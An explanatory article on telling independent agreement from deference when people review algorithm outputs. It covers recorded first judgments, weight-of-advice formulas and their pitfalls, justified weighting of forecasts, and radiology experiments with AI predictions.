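# Independent First Judgments and Weight of Advice: Telling Agreement from Deference in Human Review of Algorithms

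## Why can agreement with an algorithm hide deference?

In many settings an algorithm proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient. A risk model scores a patient's symptoms, and a family doctor decides how worried to be. When the person's decision matches the algorithm's output, the person may have reached the same conclusion independently, or may have adopted the output because the algorithm gave it. In the second case, the organisation has no second opinion to confirm the output. One way to tell the difference is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the output, and then measure how far their final decisions move toward it. Psychologists who study advice and radiologists who study computer-aided reading both use versions of this design.

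Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each check the same 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, and each ends up agreeing with the algorithm in 960 of them, or 96%. Nothing in that figure separates the two. Suppose also that both had recorded a judgment before seeing each output, and that A's first judgments matched the algorithm in 95% of cases and B's in only 70%. If neither reviewer ever abandoned a first judgment that already matched, the full record looks like this:

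| Cases out of 1,000 | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment matches the algorithm | 950 | 700 |
| First judgment differs | 50 | 300 |
| Differs at first, then ends on the algorithm's answer | 10 | 260 |
| Final decision matches the algorithm | 960 | 960 |

A changed an answer once in a hundred cases, while B changed more than a quarter of all answers, every time toward the algorithm. An organisation that stores only final decisions has only the bottom row of the table, so it cannot see this difference.

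Much research on AI assistance has also worked from that bottom row. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies often treat reliance as accepting or rejecting the output, an approximation that groups together people whose own judgment agrees with the AI and people who explicitly rely on it. Checking the accuracy of the final decisions does not solve the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that a human-AI team can gain the same accuracy by adopting correct advice more often or by telling correct advice from incorrect advice better. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time alone and copies an algorithm that is right 90% of the time improves by 20 percentage points without exercising any judgment.

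### What independent agreement adds

The value of a second opinion depends on how the reviewer reached it. Suppose the reviewer and the algorithm are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is equally likely to err whether the algorithm is right or wrong. Both are then right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Because the question has only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%.

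If the reviewer merely copies the algorithm, the two agree every time, and the agreed answer is wrong in one case in ten. If the reviewer judges independently, an agreed answer is wrong in about one case in 82.

Copying also removes the disagreements that show where the algorithm may be wrong. The independent reviewer disagrees with the algorithm in 18% of cases, and the algorithm is wrong in half of these. These disagreements include nine out of every ten mistakes the algorithm makes, so an organisation with limited time for further checks can focus on them.

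Independence is a strong assumption, and shared errors shrink the gain. If the reviewer and the algorithm are each 90% accurate and both are wrong in a share *s* of all cases, then both are right in 0.8 + *s* of cases and they agree in 0.8 + 2*s*. An agreed answer is therefore right with probability (0.8 + *s*)/(0.8 + 2*s*). With independent errors, *s* is 1%, which gives the 98.8% above. If the reviewer also makes half of the algorithm's errors, *s* is 5% and the probability falls to 94.4%. If they make the same errors, it is 90%, the same as if the reviewer had copied the algorithm, even though the reviewer never saw its output.

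Where real reviewers fall in this range depends on the task. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes human and AI errors in medical imaging as only partly overlapping. In its account, human readers tend to miss things because of fatigue, distraction or slips of perception, while AI systems tend to fail on unfamiliar data or because they lack context. That would put the gain somewhere between the extremes. The principle also holds for numerical estimates. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, explain that combining two imperfect estimates reduces error most when their errors are independent, and that the benefit shrinks when both err in the same direction.

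Hiding the output from the reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. It keeps the output from influencing the first judgment, but a reviewer who learned the task from the same guidelines or old case files as the algorithm may still share its blind spots. If A and the algorithm were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have to be right about 97.4% of the time for them to match in 95% of cases. If each is right only 90% of the time, a 95% match implies that they share three quarters of their errors. A did not defer on the cases where they matched, yet A's agreement raises the chance that the algorithm's answer is right only from 90% to about 92%.

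Some proposed workflows rely on such agreement. The radiology review describes a simulation by Ng and colleagues, run on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, in which the AI's reading replaces a second radiologist's whenever it agrees with the first, so only discordant cases go to a second human reader. The simulated workflow maintained screening performance while cutting second human readings by up to 87%. In a clinic that adopted it, the first radiologist might see the AI's verdict before judging and tend to follow it. Cases that an independent first reading would have flagged would then skip the second human reader.

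### The three recorded quantities

The design records three things for each case. The *first judgment* is what the reviewer records before seeing the algorithm's output, the *advice* is that output as the reviewer sees it, and the *final judgment* is what the reviewer decides afterwards. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, is an example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features it highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. The confidence ratings are useful because a person can become more or less sure after seeing advice without changing their answer.

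Several terms describe what may happen between a reviewer's first entry and the last. *Deference* means adopting the advice because it came from the advisor, without a supporting judgment of one's own. *Justified agreement* means reaching the same answer independently, or moving to it because the advice deserved that much weight. *Anchoring* is a pull toward a value merely because one has seen it, and even a number picked at random could have this effect. *Automation bias* is a tendency that shows over many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as a human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification.

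Deference also differs from over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Deference depends on how the reviewer came to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. A reviewer who defers to correct advice therefore leaves no errors for an auditor to find until the algorithm begins to fail.

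By these definitions, B's 260 changed answers do not by themselves establish deference. The three columns of data show that B switched but not why, so they fit both a sensible reviewer and a careless one. Telling which B was requires other information, starting with the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm is right 99% of the time, it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, so it must be right in at least 290 of the 300 cases where B first disagreed. A reviewer who knew this would have good grounds to switch in 260 of them, and arguably in more. If the algorithm is right only 80% of the time, B's first answer could have been right in as many as 200 of the 300. B kept a first answer in only 40 disputed cases, so in the worst case B gave up at least 160 correct judgments.

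*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that researchers cannot infer reliance from cases where the reviewer's first judgment already matches the algorithm's, because the reviewer may have agreed on the basis of their own judgment. That leaves 50 cases in 1,000 for learning how A treats contrary advice, compared with 300 for B. A reviewer who seldom disagrees at first may defer just as readily as one who often does, but it will take many more cases to find out.

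Researchers can estimate reliance without a first judgment, but only for groups. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimated reliance both with and without first judgments. Where the data included each participant's initial decision, the study counted how often those who had disagreed with the AI then accepted its recommendation. For other data, it compared people who saw AI advice with a control group who did not. The share of the control group that disagreed with the AI on a case showed how much room there was for change, and the difference between the two groups' average decisions measured the change. When the whole control group agreed with the AI, there was no room for change, and the study set the acceptance rate to zero. The comparison yields an average for a case or a dataset, so an employer cannot use it to determine whether a particular reviewer works like A or like B.

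### Where the design comes from

The psychological version goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, writes that they wanted to address a common situation that earlier research didn't fit, in which one person is responsible for a decision and others only advise. Research on group decisions had mostly studied equal partners without distinct roles, and research on individual decisions had left out interaction. Sniezek and Buckley's *judge-advisor system* gives the roles of judge and advisor to different parties. The judge usually forms an opinion without outside influence, receives the advice and then gives a final answer, which lets researchers isolate the effect of the advice.

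These experiments needed little adaptation to study algorithms instead of human advisors. Treffenstädt notes that in many of them, the advice already consisted of computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier studies. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a later experiment in which general practitioners estimated the probability that a patient had cancer, saw a risk algorithm's estimate, and then updated their own.

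However, researchers in this tradition did not always make full use of the first judgments they collected. According to Treffenstädt, when the judge had to choose among options, researchers usually measured advice taking as the proportion of final decisions that matched the advice. A and B both score 96% on this measure. Numerical estimates allowed a finer measure, the *weight of advice*, which is how far the judge moves from the first judgment toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

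Radiology's version is *sequential reading*, in which the radiologist interprets the image first, then sees the computer's output and may revise. A controlled mammography study described in the 2026 radiology review illustrates the concern behind such protocols. Trainees' diagnostic accuracy was about 80% when the AI was correct and 20% when incorrect output misled them. The review also notes that when software moves urgent scans to the top of a worklist, the alert itself prevents a trainee from evaluating the image blind.

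Organisations also have a legal reason to want this kind of evidence. The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of a possible tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets its start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

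Article 14 calls for awareness but does not require anyone to record a first judgment. It comes closest to requiring independence for remote biometric identification, where, with exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Even there, it does not specify whether they must form a view before seeing the system's answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, partly because the unbiased true outcome is difficult or impossible to identify for many decisions under human oversight. Recorded first judgments would show how often a reviewer deferred to the system, even where nobody can establish the right answer. Showing that the reviewer deferred too often would still require some knowledge of how accurate the system and the reviewer are.

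## How is weight of advice calculated, and where does it mislead?

For a numerical judgment, an analyst calculates the weight of advice (WOA) from the three recorded quantities:

WOA = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, then sees an algorithm's estimate of 60 and settles on 55. The doctor has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the algorithm, so the weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. The final judgment is a weighted average of the two estimates, with 0.75 on the algorithm's estimate and 0.25 on the doctor's first estimate: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

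A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the first estimate, 0.5 means the doctor moved halfway to the algorithm's figure, and 1 means the doctor adopted that figure. A negative weight means the doctor moved away from the advice, as with a final estimate of 35, which gives −0.25. A weight above 1 means the doctor went past the advice, as with a final estimate of 65, which gives 1.25. Weights below 0 or above 1 are rare, perhaps less than 5% of cases according to Løhre and Halkjelsvik.

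Weight of advice doesn't show why someone revised a judgment, and neither does a switched answer in a yes-or-no case. A doctor could score 0.75 after rereading the notes and finding a missed symptom, or by simply trusting the software.

### Typical weights and egocentric discounting

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, the students then saw an estimate drawn at random from an earlier group's answers and gave a final date. They earned a bonus for accuracy. The advisors were about as accurate as the students, with average errors of 50 and 56 years, so weights near 0.5 would have been reasonable. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Psychologists call favouring one's own estimate in this way *egocentric discounting*. The advice still cut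 the students' average error from 56 years to 45.

Yaniv attributes the discounting to people being able to recall the evidence behind their own estimate but not see the evidence behind the advisor's. Consistent with this, the better-informed half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20 and the less-informed half 0.33. Soll and Mannes (2011) tested this explanation in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* and found it inadequate. Their participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though the feedback about past accuracy was the same in both situations. The participants evidently knew how to average, and it is still unclear why they did it less when one of the estimates was theirs.

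*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of these experiments, pooling 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Earlier reviews reported lower weights of 0.2 to 0.3, but Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which suggest that the true average is somewhat lower than 0.39. The experimenters' description of the advisor mattered most. The average weight was 0.32 when the description implied poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it implied good advice. The participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although few of the studies included children or people over 65.

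Almost none of the variation among the 346 results came from sampling error. The weights differ between settings, so 0.39 is a poor benchmark for any particular reviewer. Schultze and Chen (2025) still list the underuse of advice among the robust findings of laboratory research, but most of that research has students answer general-knowledge questions for small rewards. In a cancer-risk experiment described by Løhre and Halkjelsvik, general practitioners gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54. In Løhre and Halkjelsvik's own study of a Norwegian television game show, where contestants could win up to about $10,000 and chose when to ask for advice, the average was 0.58. Whether these weights were too high depends on how accurate the advice was compared with people's own estimates, which the next section covers.

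### When the first judgment is close to the advice

If the reviewer's first judgment equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. An average weight therefore leaves out the cases in which the reviewer reached the algorithm's answer alone. These cases are the clearest evidence of independent agreement, so an auditor has to count them separately.

Experimenters can prevent the problem by constructing the advice themselves. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which a computer generated the supposed advisor's answers from each participant's first estimates. In two of them, the program kept the advice at least two years or two calories away from the first estimate. An organisation that uses a real algorithm can't control this distance.

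Cases where the first judgment and the advice are close but not identical cause more trouble, because dividing by a small gap inflates the weight. A doctor who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 4/2 = 2.0. A doctor who starts at 40, sees the same advice and also moves up four points has a weight of 4/20 = 0.2. One or two cases like the first can dominate a reviewer's average.

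Researchers usually clip extreme values to a limit or leave them out, and the choice affects the result. For example, five cases with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0 have an average of 0.6. Clipping the last value to 1 lowers the average to 0.4, and removing that case lowers it to 0.25. Schultze and colleagues used a common rule, setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) allowed values from −5 to 5 to capture people who became more confident than the advice. Averages from studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

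Clipping can also make people who ignore advice appear to use it. A doctor might ignore the algorithm but give estimates that vary by a couple of points when repeated. In three cases the doctor starts at 58 and sees advice of 60, and the final estimates are 56, 58 and 60. The weights are −1, 0 and 1, which correctly average to 0. If the analyst sets the negative value to 0, the average becomes 0.33, close to what many experiments report for people who do use advice. The distortion is worst when the first estimate is close to the advice, which will often be the case when the reviewer and the algorithm are both accurate.

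### The regression alternative

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose to stop calculating a ratio for every case. They fit a statistical model that predicts the final judgment from the first judgment and the advice. In a conference poster, Rebholz (2023) writes the model for a single piece of advice as:

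final = ω × advice + (1 − ω) × first + error

Here ω (omega) is the weight on the advice, and the error term captures variation like the inattentive doctor's. Each ω is the sum of an overall average, adjustments for the person and the task, and the effects of any other factors the researcher wants to study, such as whether the advice came from an algorithm. The adjustments for individuals make the regression "mixed-effects".

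A simplified version with one ω for all cases shows what this repairs. Subtracting the first judgment from both sides gives

final − first = ω × (advice − first) + error

The least-squares estimate of ω is an average of the individual weights in which each case counts in proportion to the square of its gap. Take one case with a first judgment of 40, advice of 60 and a final judgment of 44, and another where these are 58, 60 and 62. The individual weights are 0.2 and 2.0, and their plain average is 1.1, which describes neither case. In the regression, the first case counts 20² = 400 and the second 2² = 4, so ω is (400 × 0.2 + 4 × 2.0)/404, or about 0.22. For the three cases of the inattentive doctor, ω is 0 without clipping. A case with no gap no longer makes the calculation impossible, but it doesn't affect the estimate of ω.

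The model also handles designs that the ratio cannot, such as those with several pieces of advice at once, each with its own weight. But cases with large gaps now have most of the influence on ω, so if a reviewer treats surprising outputs differently from unsurprising ones, ω will mainly reflect the surprising ones.

Comparing reviewers makes sense only if each person's weight is reasonably consistent, and there is some evidence that it is. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, examined data from published experiments and found that scores for how strongly each participant relied on advice were highly reliable. A consistent score can still mislead if it averages over very different kinds of response.

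### Choosing, averaging and the two-stage account

A reviewer with an average weight of 0.3 may move about a third of the way toward each output, or may never move by that amount. The table shows three reviewers, C, D and E, with this same average.

| Reviewer | Ignores the advice | Compromises | Adopts the advice | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% of cases | never | 30% of cases | 0.3 |
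| D | never | every case, moving 30% of the way | never | 0.3 |
| E | 50% of cases | 40% of cases, moving halfway | 10% of cases | 0.3 |

D's own judgment contributes to every final answer, but in three cases out of ten, C's final answer is the algorithm's. Someone looking for deference would want to examine those cases first, but couldn't tell from the average that they exist.

Real data often look more like C or E than like D. Soll and Larrick (2009) pointed out that the distribution of weights typically has peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Some people choose between their own estimate and the advice, while others average the two. When the two sources are about equally accurate, averaging usually beats picking one, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Weights were also spread out in Yaniv's experiment, where the average was 0.27. Of the 450 individual answers,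 58% had weights of about 0.3 or less, 20% were around the middle and 22% were about 0.7 or more.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that separates these responses. In its first stage, a person declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, in which they settle how far to move. The average weight is then

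share who adopt + (share who compromise × average weight among compromises)

For reviewer E, this is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The model estimates the two stages separately, so a researcher can test, for example, whether changing the advisor affects how often people adopt the advice or how far they move when they compromise.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was relatively rare. But responses varied a great deal across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. An auditor therefore has to look at each reviewer's distribution of weights rather than assume a typical mixture of responses.

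The two-stage account also helps explain conflicting results on whether people give more weight to algorithms or to other people. Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited over 1,100 online workers for a series of experiments. In four tasks, participants answered on a slider from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw advice on the same scale and answered again. Everyone received advice from the same source, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, and was told that it was 80% accurate. Only the label differed, with half the participants told that the advice came from an AI and half that it came from people.

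With the AI label, participants changed their answers about six percentage points more often when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes, and about six points less often when detecting sarcasm. This matched their beliefs, since most thought that an AI would do better on the first three tasks and that people would do better on sarcasm. Among the changed answers, the weights did not differ significantly between the two labels. The label apparently affected whether people used the advice but had little effect on how much they used it. In a smaller test, 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion changed about 30% of their answers under either label.

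Different measures can also give different answers on the same data. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic than to identical advice labelled as human, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed their work with the two-stage model and found that the effect came from the first stage, with both laypeople and experts more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm. Rebholz fitted the regression model to one of the same experiments and found that laypeople gave the algorithm more weight but experts treated the two sources alike. These results need not contradict each other, because experts could adopt an algorithm's answer more often and still give it the same average weight as a person's if they also ignored it more often or moved less when they compromised.

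### How weight changes with distance

The weight a reviewer gives advice also depends on how far the advice lies from the first judgment. Yaniv found in two further experiments that well-informed participants gave less weight to more distant advice. In one of them, their average weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.27 for intermediate and 0.17 for far advice. Less-informed participants showed no steady decline in that experiment. People who know something about the subject may treat a very different answer as a sign that the advisor is wrong.

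Yaniv sorted the advice into only three distances from the participant's first estimate, which could hide what happens when the two are very close. Schultze and colleagues varied the distance in small steps. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and then saw advice 5% to 75% higher or lower than their own figure. The advice supposedly came from someone who had ranked seventh out of 100 in an earlier study. Later experiments used calorie counts and historical dates, extended the range to 150%, and in two cases added an advisor who had supposedly ranked 78th. Altogether, 344 people took part.

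In all six experiments, people gave near advice little weight. The weight rose with distance, peaking at about 64% in the combined data, and then declined slowly. The rise was statistically significant in every experiment, but the decline was significant in only three. Near advice received little weight mostly because people did not change their estimates at all. In two of the experiments, they ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time and moderately distant advice 20% to 40% of the time. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people regard a close enough figure as practically the same as their own and see no reason to adjust.

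Unlike the weight, the distance people moved kept growing as the advice got further away. Someone who goes from 100 to 120 after seeing 150 has a weight of 0.4. Someone who goes from 100 to 136 after seeing 220 has a weight of only 0.3, but has moved nearly twice as far. If the estimate sets a drug dose or a loan amount, the advice changes the second person's decision more. A low weight on distant advice therefore does not prove that the advice had little influence.

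Distance also complicates comparisons between reviewers. A skilled reviewer whose first judgments are usually close to the algorithm's may have a low average weight mainly because small gaps seldom prompt any change. Another reviewer who responds the same way to gaps of the same size, but whose first judgments are often far from the algorithm's, may have a higher average. A fair comparison uses cases with similar gaps or includes distance in the regression.

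The distance between the advice and the first estimate also affects how confident people feel. Schultze and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Confidence rose most when the advice was close to the first estimate, which is also when people were least likely to change their estimate. In the first experiment, the gain disappeared once the advice was more than about 35% to 40% away. The extra confidence is justified only if the two estimates are independent and neither source is badly biased.

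A doctor who estimates a risk of 58, sees the algorithm's estimate of 60 and keeps 58 has a weight of advice of 0. But seeing a similar estimate may have made the doctor confident enough to skip a further test. Only confidence ratings taken before and after the advice would show this effect.

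## How much weight on the advice would be justified?

The *justified weight* on advice is the one that would make the final judgments most accurate. It depends on how accurate the reviewer and the algorithm are, and on how similar their errors are, so a weight of advice of 0.8 can be too high, too low or exactly right.

Suppose that neither party's errors lean high or low on average. Let s1 be the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors, which measures their typical size, and s2 that of the algorithm's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the reviewer gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final judgment is (1 − w) times the reviewer's error plus w times the algorithm's. The average squared error is then

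(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)·s1² + 2w·s2² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s1·s2 = 0

Solving for w gives the justified weight:

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Bates and Granger worked out this approach for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). The table applies the formula to five cases.

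| Reviewer's typical error (s1) | Algorithm's typical error (s2) | Correlation (r) | Justified weight | Typical error of the final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.7 |

If the algorithm's errors are half the size of the reviewer's and unrelated to them, a weight of 0.8 on the advice is exactly right. A reviewer who used 0.39, the average in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, would have a typical error of 6.4 and would be more accurate if they copied the algorithm.

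If the correlation is 0.5, reviewers are most accurate when they adopt the algorithm's estimate completely, because their first judgment contains nothing that would improve it. The weight is 1 both for a reviewer who knows this and for one who never thinks about the case.

The justified weight is above 1 when r is greater than s2/s1. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) describe the same result in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* as a negative weight on the less accurate forecast. A weight above 1 makes sense if the reviewer tends to make the same errors as the algorithm, but larger. If such a reviewer's estimate is 40 and the algorithm's is 60, both are probably too low, and with r = 0.8 the best estimate is about 67.

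When the first judgment and the advice are equally accurate, the justified weight is 0.5 at any correlation between their errors below 1, but the benefit of averaging depends on that correlation. Averaging cuts the typical error from 10 to 7.1 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 9.7 if the correlation is 0.9. The size of the justified weight therefore doesn't show how useful the advice is.

### Misjudging who is more accurate

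Reviewers rarely know s1 and s2, so they have to act on a guess. The formula implies that a wrong weight adds (chosen weight − justified weight)² × (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2) to the average squared error. In the first case in the table, a weight of 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8 raises the typical error only from 4.5 to 4.6, while a weight of 0.5 raises it to 5.6.

The extra error from a wrong weight depends only on its distance from the justified weight, which makes reviewers' strategies easy to compare. Reviewers can average the two estimates, choose the one they trust more, or weight them by how accurate they believe each source to be. A reviewer with correct beliefs does best by weighting. If the errors are independent, averaging beats choosing the better source unless one party's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's.

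Mistaken beliefs change the ranking. The next table assumes independent errors and an overconfident reviewer, who believes the ratio of their own squared error to the algorithm's is a third of its true value.

| Typical errors | Weighting, correct beliefs | Weighting, mistaken beliefs | Choosing, mistaken beliefs | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 10, algorithm 5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
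| Reviewer 10, algorithm 9 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

In the top row, the algorithm is so much better that even this reviewer recognises it. Choosing then means adopting its estimate every time, which works well. Weighting does slightly worse because the reviewer gives the algorithm a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. If the reviewer were wrong by a factor of two rather than three, weighting would again be more accurate, with a typical error of 4.7.

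In the bottom row, the reviewer and the algorithm are almost equally accurate, but the reviewer wrongly believes that their own judgment is better. If they choose one estimate, they ignore the algorithm altogether. Choosing is risky because a reviewer who is wrong about which estimate is better completely discards the better one. Averaging does best here because it doesn't depend on knowing who is more accurate. A reviewer who can't tell the two apart should therefore average, and one who has good evidence of a clear difference should give more weight to the more accurate estimate.

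### Counting the same evidence twice

The justified weight also depends on how much the errors overlap, and people seem poor at allowing for this. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, studied pairs of people who agreed on a first estimate and then received advice. If everyone is equally accurate and all errors are independent, the pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so the justified weight on one advisor falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If both members make the same errors, the second adds no information and the justified weight stays at 1/2.

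Their first experiment included questions on which people's errors fell about equally on both sides of the truth, and others on which almost everyone erred in the same direction. Pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did on both types of question (0.23 against 0.40 on the first, and 0.27 against 0.39 on the second). The pairs acted as though working together had made their judgment more accurate, even on questions where both members were likely to make the same mistake.

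An algorithm that uses the same evidence as the reviewer creates a similar problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Based on one flag alone, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. If the AI only reprocessed evidence the doctor had already used, a doctor who treats its flag as separate evidence will be far too confident.

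Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person who makes this mistake, known as *correlation neglect*. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the overlap is low, the person still benefits from seeing the AI's output. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a capable enough AI improves them. When the overlap is high, either the person alone or the AI alone always does at least as well as the person with AI assistance.

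The justified-weight formula shows how advice can do harm. If the reviewer's typical error is 5, the algorithm's is 10 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the justified weight is 0. A reviewer who assumed that the errors were independent would give the algorithm a weight of 0.2, which seems modest, but their typical error would rise from 5 to 5.3. A reviewer who used the advice perfectly would never be worse off for seeing it, because they could always ignore it.

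### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own reading

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested both whether people give the advice the wrong weight and whether they overlook shared evidence. In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the X-ray.

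To see how a radiologist used the AI, the researchers needed the same person's judgment of the same patient with and without it. They collected both judgments from 68 of the radiologists. Of these, 33 read 60 patients under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between repeated readings to let memories fade. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists also assessed every patient. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

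The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdicts.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a *Bayesian benchmark*, meaning the probability that someone would reach by combining all the evidence correctly. They fitted a model of the form:

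log odds of final judgment = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds of own judgment

A person who matched the benchmark would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI added to what they already knew. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The 0.26 isn't a weight of advice, because it applies to log odds and because b and d needn't add up to 1.

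Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction are independent, the correct answer is 60%. With the estimated values of b and d, and leaving out the model's constant term, the radiologist would say 32%, which gives the AI far too little weight. Now suppose the AI's prediction reflects only a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account. The prediction adds no information, so the correct answer is still 20%, but the radiologist would again say 32%, which gives the AI too much weight.

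Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still move part of the way in the right direction and gain something. Treating shared evidence as new can also move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that it would do so in 21.5% of assessments, and in those the AI increased the average distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 24.7% of assessments, it would move the radiologist in the right direction and no further than the evidence warranted, and the distance fell by 0.111. In the other 53.8%, it would move the radiologist in the right direction but too far, and the distance rose by 0.033. Weighted by their shares, these effects almost exactly cancel.

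Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of their analysis, so the choice of model deserves some caution. The lack of an average benefit is more secure, since it held under several other definitions of the correct diagnosis. The numbers come from one algorithm and one group of readers. A more accurate algorithm would justify more weight, and radiologists might treat it differently.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses a Bayesian benchmark to examine what happens to information that the AI lacks. In the experiment, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI predictions, the history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed benchmark, and it helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. The pattern reversed when the AI predictions were shown, and radiologists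 who had both the history and the AI predictions ended up further from the benchmark in those same cases.

If the AI makes the reading of the image more precise, a sensible radiologist will rely less on the patient's history, because the history then has less to add. But the value that radiologists drew from the history fell by about 2.6 times as much as the benchmark justified. This happened at all levels of diagnostic difficulty and in every skill group except the most skilled. The radiologists remained active, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

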